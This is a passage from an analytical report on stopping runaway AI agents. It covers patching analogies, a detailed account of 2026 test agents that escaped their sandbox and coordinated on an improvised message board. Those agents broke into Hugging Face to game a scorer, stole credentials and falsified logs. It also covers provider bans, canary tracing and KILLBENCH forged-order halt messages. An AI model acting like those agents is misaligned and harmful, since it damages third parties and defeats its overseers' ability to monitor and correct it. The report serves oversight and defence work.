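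The government did not report any broken computers in its accounts of these operations. That is somewhat reassuring, but owners who didn't know the FBI had accessed their computers would have been unlikely to blame the FBI for a fault.

### One vendor, millions of owners

A patch can fix a flaw that every copy of a worm needs to infect a machine, and the protection lasts until attackers find another flaw. One company writes the patch, but each owner decides whether and when to install it, so patching is slow and incomplete even when the patch is available months before the worm appears.

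Court-ordered removal needs far fewer decisions than patching, because one agency and one magistrate can reach every American machine that still contacts its control server. The collateral damage so far seems small, but the process starts late. The FBI's Exchange operation began more than five weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and Emotet had been around since 2014. Removal also doesn't block the route the malware used to get in, so the same machine can be infected again.

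### Updating an agent

A company that hosts a model can retrain or replace it on its own servers, without waiting for customers to install a patch. Agents get the new version with their next request. If the company lets customers stay on an older version, it has to withdraw that too. But retraining is less certain to work than a patch. A program patched to check the length of incoming messages will reject every overlong one, whereas a retrained model is only less likely to repeat the misbehaviour, and may still do so in a situation nobody tested.

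A patch to one of the agent's tools is more reliable but closes only one route. Suppose the website tester rented too many servers because a cloud company failed to enforce a spending limit. The company can fix the fault for all its customers at once, but the agent still has its task and may turn to another cloud company. Slammer could enter a machine only through one flaw, so patching that flaw kept it out.

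Removal by command would also be harder. Police could seize the server that hands out assignments to a group of agents and use it to send an order to stop. If the program running each agent has a stop command, this could work as it did for Coreflood. If the program only passes the order to the model as text, whether the agent stops depends on the model's response, and some models have not followed such instructions in tests.

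Rule 41(b)(6)(B) would help only if the agents had broken into the machines they were running on. An agent running on servers its operator rents hasn't damaged those servers, so investigators would need an ordinary warrant or the cloud company's cooperation.

A developer cannot update weights that someone has already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but existing copies of the old one will keep working without any contact with the developer. The FBI could find machines infected with QakBot because they kept connecting to the botnet's servers. A downloaded model makes no such connections, so police would have to find each copy some other way before they could delete it.

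## How runaway AI agents were stopped in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models behind these agents ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have ended every run at any time. But it didn't know its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

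OpenAI described the incident in a technical report that August. The report gives the times of the main events to the minute, in UTC, so most of the delays can be calculated. It is the company's account of its own mistakes. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the independent researchers it invited did not examine how it detected the agents or responded.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

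The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and could get software packages only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for its research systems.

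Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent stuck on one of these tasks often looked for another way to score, and Artifactory was one of the few things it could reach. Agents discovered they could leave notes there, and other agents found the notes and replied.

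Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

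The agents divided up the work. The leading coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the job. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. But no single agent was indispensable. The leading coordinator's share of assignments had fallen to about 5% by 11 July as others became more active, so removing it would not have disabled the group the way arresting an operator can disable a botnet.

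Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly after information about the scoring program. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check their logs and reject any answer obtained by cheating, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes every important omission. The figure of 1,200 comes from a simple text search of the logs and is probably close. Their account of motive is less certain because it rests on some 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of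 the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors, some of which they noticed only after a while.

### Chances to stop the agents before 11 July

An agent left the first note on Artifactory on 12 May, asking whether anyone had a file missing from its task. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. The company's report does not mention anyone halting them.

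On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. They could have stopped the agents then, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before the alert, but responders seem not to have discovered this until July.

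Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. The next day responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, without the shared login the agents had used and with the known flaw blocked.

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt server, so the new barrier had held for at most a day of testing. By 16:01 there was a new message board. The research model had trained while the old board was open, and OpenAI thinks this training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels of this kind, a habit that clearing the server did not remove.

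| Date | What OpenAI had noticed | What it did | Time left before Hugging Face's first leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Use of the board and of the internet | No halt reported | Six and a half weeks |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the network through Artifactory | Let the run continue | Two weeks |
| 5 July | Agents in control of Artifactory | Took the server offline and revoked credentials | Five days |
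| 7 July | No new problem | Resumed cyber evaluations | About four days |
| 8 July | No alert reported | Nothing | Three days |

Ending the run of 27 June would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that carried it out came from runs started on or after 7 July. Suspending the whole test until somebody understood the message board might have prevented it. OpenAI says the board's significance was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response when they repaired the server. Responders had described the board a week earlier, but that information seems not to have reached the people who decided to resume testing.

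### Hugging Face shuts the agents out

On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned internal data to the agents, including credentials for the company's own systems. By 16:07 the agents were running commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of the company's clusters (groups of servers managed together).

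Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, the longer account is more self-critical and says that several tools had raised alerts but nobody had put them together while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

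The company's security team cut network access on Monday 13 July. The last action it recovered from the agents' logs came at 14:14, nearly 58 hours after the first leak. The company also fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do all this without anyone's permission and without knowing whose agents they were. But it could protect only itself, much as a provider that blocked port 1434 in 2003 protected only its own network.

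The attack was already shrinking before Hugging Face cut the agents off. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July, noze reports. The largest fall in activity came a day before the cutoff, and no account credits it to anyone's decision to stop the agents. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, and by that morning every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified was gone. The researchers don't know why. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer. Early on 13 July, the remaining agents still copied four private code repositories.

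Safeguards on commercial models then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the agents' logs with hosted models, but the providers' filters, which were meant to stop attackers from using the models, blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

### Orders through public services

Botnet operators rented servers at companies like McColo or registered domain names, and defenders could target either. The agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face instead of setting up their own server. A script they installed on Hugging Face's machines checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results to it.

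They also used text-sharing sites, file-sharing services and a tool that records web requests, with more than a hundred addresses, each used once. They used a previously leaked password to store files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. Their base outside OpenAI was a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

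A firewall that filters sites by reputation would not have flagged any of these channels, as noze points out, because the sites have good reputations. The agents also scrambled what they sent, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken.

Hugging Face could readily close the channel that carried the commands because it ran the dataset. Several companies owned the other channels, and each saw only part of the traffic. But reusing the same outside account for several days put the agents at a disadvantage, because it left the same name in two companies' records.

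### Two companies investigating one attack

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. It thought the attacker might have tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or might be running an open-weight model without any. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model provider, if any, to contact. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

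OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials while investigating a different attack. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual requests on its internal research systems. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and then examined the files that agents had stored at Organization 1, which contained the credentials. On 20 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face so that it could cancel them.

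Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It said its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, describes this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the activity came from its own agents.

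By then 12 days had passed since the agents regained internet access, nine since the first leak, seven since Hugging Face cut them off, and four since Hugging Face published its disclosure, which described an attack by a swarm of agents. It might have taken longer if other agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off the alarm.

Inference was close to an ideal chokepoint in this case. Every agent needed it, and the one company that supplied it could cut it off without consulting a carrier, a registrar or a judge. The delay came from the time OpenAI took to notice that there was anything to shut down. In the McColo case, too, gathering the evidence took months and the disconnection took a day, but McColo's carriers could at least say that the abuse was on somebody else's servers.

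### What OpenAI cut, and in what order

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of the machine running their sandbox and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

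| When | What OpenAI cut | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 | Active ExploitGym runs (start of shutdown) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First hours of 20 July | Six pods (running software units) that agents had created, 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, 22 administrator accounts | From about 12 hours |
| 20 July | New ExploitGym runs, and outbound traffic from the agents' research environment | Within 36 hours |
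| By 23 July | All known work using the research model's family; access to its weights | Up to four and a half days |
| 25 July | Training and inference for the research model and models derived from it | Six days |
| 29 July | One more saved version of the model, which had little traffic | Ten days |

The company first ended the dangerous runs, then removed the accounts and network routes the agents had used, and finally withdrew the model from other work. That order makes sense if the aim is to stop the immediate harm with the least disruption to research. But it left versions of the model available to other agents for days, while nobody knew how widely the behaviour had spread.

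The entries for 23 and 25 July seem inconsistent, since shutting down all the family's work should have left nothing to stop two days later. Models derived from the research model may explain the discrepancy. More significantly, responders missed one version until 29 July. Defenders against a worm expect to miss some infected machines, but this was a copy of the developer's own model on its own systems. OpenAI is now building a tool that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

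### What remained after the runs ended

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that OpenAI could halt its agents from its own servers, whereas Morris had no way to recall his worm.

Even so, if OpenAI had stopped all its agents on 12 July, the script on Hugging Face's machines would have kept checking for commands every five seconds. Anyone else who could write to the dataset might then have sent it commands. The stolen credentials would also have kept working until Hugging Face replaced them, just as Microsoft's patches did not remove the web shells already on Exchange servers.

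On 19 July, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory on OpenAI's own systems, using a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage. The new agents ran on a different model from the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so stopping the earlier model would not have been enough without also finding what its agents had left behind. The clean-up after this second break-in included rebuilding the whole cluster.

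### Catching the next one sooner

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its research. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the thirty-minute rule for pausing a flagged agent, that would have left enough time to pause the agents before the break-in.

There is some reason to believe this claim. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues found them uninterested in hiding their reasoning. But OpenAI made the judgement after it had already studied the attack. The agents did put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, they made a log show one command while a different one ran. The researchers found only small trials of this, but they might have missed a more skilful forgery.

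The incident is also poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, because these agents ran without the filters and instructions that OpenAI builds into its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into surrounding systems when it added the standard instructions and software from ChatGPT. The incident is better evidence on response times, although conditions were favourable because OpenAI ran the model, the sandbox and the test, and had full logs of all three. A provider whose customer runs the agent's program elsewhere sees only the requests to the model.

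### Activity that outsiders found first

In September the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May. They had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign of a successful break-in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing went further.

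This activity went unnoticed for about four months, compared with nine days for the July attack, and the person who noticed it worked for neither company. Outside researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a disused German wiki and on RubyGems, a public repository of code for the Ruby programming language. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had made them public.

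Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, and refer to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. Recorded incidents are those that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so a typical runaway agent probably takes longer to spot than they suggest.

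## Model API access, and experiments in tracing and stopping agents from outside

When an agent belongs to a customer, the company that runs its model sees the requests but not what the agent does with the answers. The company can still cut off the agent's access once somebody identifies the account it uses.

### What a provider can cut off

A provider's mildest option is to refuse a single request. Providers block some requests automatically using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. After a refusal, the agent keeps running and may reword the request or move on to another part of its task.

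A provider can also throttle an account by limiting how many requests it may send in a given time. At one request a minute, a task of two hundred steps would take more than three hours, which gives people time to check what the agent is doing. Banning the account stops every agent that uses it, including the customer's harmless ones.

Withdrawing a model affects all its users, but it may not stop a particular agent, because the same account can often use other models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a user who moved from one Claude model to another after the company deprecated the first.

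After a ban, the agent's program gets an error message instead of its next decision, but software the agent has already installed elsewhere keeps running. One hacktivist used Claude to plant a web shell on one site. He also used a WordPress plugin that collected passwords and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the site. Once in place, all of this worked without a model, so the victims had to remove it themselves.

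### Ten days of bans in the GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, at times performing several operations a second.

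The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, so it would have been hard to detect with a classifier that judges one request at a time. According to Anthropic, the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Closing an account is quick, so they presumably spent most of that time finding the accounts. Meanwhile, the attackers could still do a lot of damage through any account not yet found. In the report's examples, Claude takes one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Even if both steps took the longest time, ten days would allow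 about two dozen such rounds.

Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it banned or how long the group had been active before anyone noticed. It found signs that the group had given other teams lasting access to victims' systems. Those teams may not have needed Claude, so warning the victims mattered as much as the bans.

Anthropic routinely bans accounts for malicious cyber activity. It banned 832 between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

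### Stolen keys, resellers and second providers

A banned operator may be able to continue on someone else's account. Anthropic found that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist with the web shell ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. His requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, so banning the accounts would have cut off the owners too.

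Such access is easy to buy. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) examines data that thieves stole from 5,871 infected computers and posted online on 2 August 2026. The data included dozens of working API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for AI and other technology services. A session token lets a thief use an account without logging in. Sellers offer access to AI models at 70–90% below the normal price. One, which got its access with free sign-up credits from Amazon, had nearly 900 active users. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft, but Anthropic's own cases support his account.

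Resellers also make it harder to single out one user. Anthropic investigated one account and found that it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Banning a reseller's account cuts off all its customers, but they can look for another reseller.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days. The platform also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and an agent's program could likewise switch to another company's model after a ban. Anthropic told the other affected AI companies what it had found, but each had to decide for itself whether to act.

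Anthropic selected these cases as especially notable, and they involve people determined to keep their access. A business whose agent goes wrong during an ordinary task normally uses its own paid account and has no reason to evade a ban. A ban would probably stop that agent, unless the agent had picked up somebody else's key, as OpenAI's agents picked up other people's credentials in July.

### Linking an agent to an account

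An agent's victim can see what the agent does but not which account is paying for its model, while the model's provider can see the account and the text sent to the model but not the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the agent's actions to the account with canaries, which are pieces of recognisable content that the agent reads and passes to its model.

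1. A trusted authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a canary where the agent will read it. This could be a reply in a chat or a file on a server the agent is likely to search.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the canary. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to every provider that takes part.
3. Each provider searches the text that its models received in that window. It doesn't show the authority other customers' data.
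4. The provider reviews the accounts that match. It can then warn the customer, throttle or close the account, or give the authority the details under legal process.

The simplest canary is a random reference code. In the experiments, a text search found every code that reached the model. Some codes did not reach it, because programs that read web pages for an agent often strip or summarise the pages first. When another language model condensed the page, codes in the eight best positions still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

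An operator who wants to hide can have incoming text reworded, which may destroy the code. In that case, Chocron and colleagues use traits that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Each trait is common, so the authority secretly picks several from a longer list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them.

The researchers tested this with three kinds of agent. They generated 200,000 artificial conversations, took web pages from a public archive, and had an agent attack 15 websites built for the purpose. These are their results with five traits:

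| What the agent does | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holds conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Attacks test websites | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of possible traits and altered any that appeared. This worked well in conversations but also removed information the agent needed. In a version with nine traits, messages roughly doubled in length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers.

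### How many innocent accounts would match

The false-match rates look low until one considers how many sessions a large provider handles at once. If *S* innocent sessions are active in the window, *f* is the false-match rate, and the authority repeats the test *r* times with new traits, the expected number of innocent sessions that match every time is

$$E = S f^{r}$$

With 100,000 sessions and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, one test would flag 1,500 innocent sessions. A second test would reduce that to about 23, and a third to less than one, while the right session would still match all three times in about 90% of cases. These figures optimistically assume that errors are independent, but an innocent session that contains many of the traits will tend to match again. The agent also has to come back to read each new canary. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for people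 to review, and banning anyone automatically after one match would be unwise.

A random code avoids the problem because it is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session. It also needs no specially trained detector, so it's the more useful method against an agent whose operator isn't hiding.

No commercial provider took part in the tests. The marked web pages and attack sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find, and the false-match rate for attacks comes from only 150 sessions. The method also needs logs, and some customers pay for a service that keeps none. If the agent is using a stolen key, the search leads to the key's owner, who can at least cancel the key. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run on the operator's own hardware, because no outside company has a log to search.

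They give the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the gap they want to close. Searching model providers' logs might have helped there even after the agents had gone, since any long, distinctive passage an agent has read can serve as a canary. Hugging Face could have sent the providers a line of the internal data its server returned on 11 July. OpenAI would have found it only by searching the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' requests.

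### Stopping an agent with text on a web page

A website can also try to stop an agent without knowing whose it is. Agents read pages as text, and that text can change what they do next. Attackers exploit this to misdirect agents. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* presents KILLBENCH, which tests whether a site owner can use the same weakness to halt an agent.

The researchers gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws, to carry out on seven mock websites. They added a message to the second page of each run and recorded whether the agent stopped on reading it. Some agents refused the task before they got that far, so the researchers corrected for this:

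$$\text{halt rate} = \frac{K}{1-R}$$

Here *K* is the share of all runs that stopped at the message and *R* is the share that the agent had already refused. With one message, GPT-5.2 stopped in 62.8% of runs and had already refused in 24.2%, which gives a halt rate of 82.8%.

There were four kinds of message: a forged order that appeared to come from the system running the agent, a legal notice forbidding automated access, a message that an automated search picked from many candidates, and a string of near-gibberish that a program had optimised to make a model refuse. The table shows average halt rates for Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, except in the last row, which covers a single downloaded model.

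| Agent | Message picked by search | Forged order | Legal notice | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text-based agent | 57% | 63% | 30% | 5% |
| Agent that also uses images | 70% | 71% | 37% | 4% |
| Agent told to ignore such messages | 16% | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Downloaded model without safety training | 39% | 36% | 0.2% | 0% |

The best single result was 98%, for Grok 4.3 with images. Gemma 4 was much harder to stop, averaging 9% over all messages and set-ups, compared with 46% for GPT-5.2.

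The downloaded model never refused a harmful task at the outset, but two of the messages stopped it in between a third and half of runs. The researchers suggest that removing its safety training changed how it responded to its user but not to instructions on a web page. A website may therefore be able to stop some agents that no provider can shut off. However, an operator who runs the model himself can tell it to ignore these messages.

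The messages also stopped agents doing legitimate work. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks without any message, 22% with the message picked by search, and less than 2% with either the forged order or the legal notice. A shop that put such a message on every page would stop its customers' agents as well as dangerous ones. The researchers suggest using the messages only where an agent could do serious harm, such as on payment pages.

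Small differences between these results don't mean much, because the researchers ran each combination only once. GPT-5.2 also completed 38% of the harmful tasks with no message but about 60% with gibberish, although one would expect similar figures. The gap between gibberish and the better messages is too large for this discrepancy to explain.

### Agents that nobody has prepared for

In a real incident, the site owner wouldn't know which model the agent used or what its task was. KILLBENCH selected its search-based message using models other than Gemma 4 and only three of the eight kinds of task. Across all eight, the message stopped the ordinary Gemma 4 agent about as often as the forged order did. But in four of the five kinds not used in the selection, it stopped the agent in 0–18% of runs, compared with 26–52% for the forged order. A message tuned on known tasks may therefore do much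 worse on new ones.

The tests also guaranteed that the agent read the message. A real agent might never open that page, or its program might drop the text before the model saw it, so the halt rates are closer to an upper limit. They may fall as developers try to make models ignore instructions planted on web pages, because an agent that ignores an attacker's instructions may well ignore a site owner's.

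However, most of the tests used agents with harmful assignments. An agent that does damage while pursuing an innocent task, such as the website tester, is more like the 250 harmless agents. The forged order and the legal notice kept those agents from finishing almost every time. That makes the messages poor at stopping only harmful agents, but it suggests they might stop the website tester. This evidence is indirect, because none of the harmless agents was causing damage when it read the message.

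### Model access and the six tests

Every agent on a hosted model depends on the provider for inference, and the provider can close a known account at once under its own terms. Finding the account takes much longer, as the ten days in the GTG-1002 case show. A ban does little collateral damage if the account belongs to the agent's operator, but more if it belongs to a reseller or to the owner of a stolen key. A message on a web page can stop an agent without anyone finding its account or involving the provider, but it also stops harmless agents.

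How long a ban keeps an agent stopped depends mostly on its operator. An operator who wants the agent stopped won't look for a new account, but one who doesn't can buy access, switch to a competitor (no provider can order another to refuse a customer), or run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

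## Cloud accounts and credentials

Banning an agent from its model doesn't shut down the servers it has rented or disable the passwords it has found. A cloud company can suspend the account behind the servers, and whoever issued a password, key or token can cancel it, even if they don't know which model the agent uses.

### What a suspension stops

A cloud account gives its holder virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server), storage, and internet addresses where others can reach them. The holder's programs manage all of these through the cloud company's API.

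When Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspends an account, every API request from it fails and the customer can't reach stored data or running machines, according to an answer on the AWS support forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*. AWS doesn't immediately delete the data or terminate the machines, and charges continue. Terminating a machine on AWS means deleting it, whereas a stopped machine can start again, so it's unclear from the answer whether the machines keep running. If an agent's program is running on one of them and still has an internet connection, it could keep calling its model and using accounts elsewhere. Anyone who asks for a suspension should therefore also ask the company to stop the machines and disconnect them.

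Domain names registered through an AWS account keep working longer after the account closes, because AWS sends daily notices for up to five days before suspending them.

Suspension is reversible for a while. AWS either reactivates or deactivates a suspended account after 90 days, according to its *Effect of account actions on Resource Explorer multi-account search*. During that time, investigators can ask for the agent's files, and a customer suspended by mistake can recover the account.

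### An agent on somebody else's account

If an agent has broken into another company's account, suspending the account also stops the victim from using it. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reports an intrusion, observed by the security firm Sysdig, in which an attacker used language models to do much of the work. The attacker started with keys the victim had left in public storage and gained administrator access to its AWS account in under ten minutes. Sysdig inferred the use of AI partly from odd mistakes, such as attempts to use accounts that didn't exist.

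By then, cancelling the leaked keys would have achieved little. The attacker had created new ones, acted through 19 identities within the account, and set up a server that it could enter without AWS credentials. Suspending the account would have blocked all the identities at once, but also cut the victim off from its own systems. The alternative, finding and removing each identity and server separately, is slower and easier to get wrong.

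A company can avoid this choice with its own agents by giving each a separate account. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* recommends this mainly so that the company can block the agent's account from renting large machines. The company could also suspend that account without disrupting anything else.

In InfoQ's main example, which resembles the case of the website tester, an operator gave an agent full access to AWS and told it to scan a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five large servers and then duplicated the whole setup several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30 (AWS later accepted $1,894). Members of the hobbyist network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS logs new servers within minutes, but its cost figures can be 24 hours old, so an alert on new servers would have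 come much sooner than an alert on spending.

### Identity checks for renting computers

An agent that loses one cloud account is harder to stop if it or its operator can easily open another. Cloud companies told the US government that the data they collect from new customers varies, but that they normally require an email address and a payment method, according to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The department observed that foreign attackers quickly move to replacement servers, sometimes through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

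The department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials. They would collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to access the account. They would also have to identify anyone who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Each company could design its own checks but would have to say when it would refuse or close the account of a customer who failed them. Foreign resellers would have the same duties. The department could also order companies to bar particular foreign persons, or customers from countries with many offenders.

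The proposal has not become law. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step since comments closed on 29 April 2024. One of the proposal's two legal bases, the 2023 executive order on AI, has been revoked (Federal Register, 2025). The other, a 2021 order on cyber attacks, still appears in the renewal of the national emergency (Federal Register, 2026).

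A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may now need to know their customers' customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale also questions whether the Commerce Department has the power to impose all of these requirements, since a bill that would grant that power has not passed.

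The November rule will rarely affect a single runaway agent. Its threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, but one of the test agents in KILLBENCH used a model running on a single graphics card. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes identity checks only above a compute threshold, which makes sense for preventing large training runs but would miss most agents. The 2024 proposal set no minimum, so it would be more useful for stopping a runaway agent.

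Even so, a verified name helps a cloud company find and close a customer's other accounts only on its own service. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that identity checks could make new accounts hard to open, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among other providers or countries. The checks also don't help when an agent uses a stolen account, because the name on file is the victim's.

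The checks would also affect many innocent people. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that cloud companies could identify their foreign customers only by asking American customers for proof too. The department had said companies wouldn't need to verify Americans' identities, but it also asked for advice on how to tell the two groups apart, so the objection seems fair.

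### Keys, tokens and the last hour

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request. The service looks up the key's owner and permissions. Many keys never expire, so one that a developer saved in a file years ago may still work. Cancelling a key usually takes effect quickly, because the next lookup fails.

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. If the website tester needs to read its owner's calendar, the owner signs in and approves the request, and the tester's program receives a token that permits only reading the calendar. *xChk* (2026), a proposal for identifying people and their agents, names Okta, Microsoft and Google among the companies that issue such tokens.

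OAuth tokens often come in pairs. The access token lets a program use the service for a short time, commonly about an hour. The refresh token lets the program get a new access token when the old one expires.

A service can check many access tokens without contacting the issuer. The issuer writes the user, the permissions and the expiry time into each token and signs it digitally. The service then verifies only the signature and the expiry time, which saves time on every request. But if the issuer later revokes a program's access, this check doesn't detect it, so the service accepts the token until it expires.

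If the access token has an hour left and the agent takes one action a second, the agent can take 3,600 more actions after the revocation. With a five-minute token, it could take at most 300. Both figures assume that the issuer has also cancelled the refresh token, since otherwise the agent can get another access token.

The service could close this gap by checking every request with the issuer or by keeping a list of revoked tokens, though either would slow it down somewhat. In an emergency the issuer could replace its signing key, but once services stopped accepting the old key, every other user's token would fail too.

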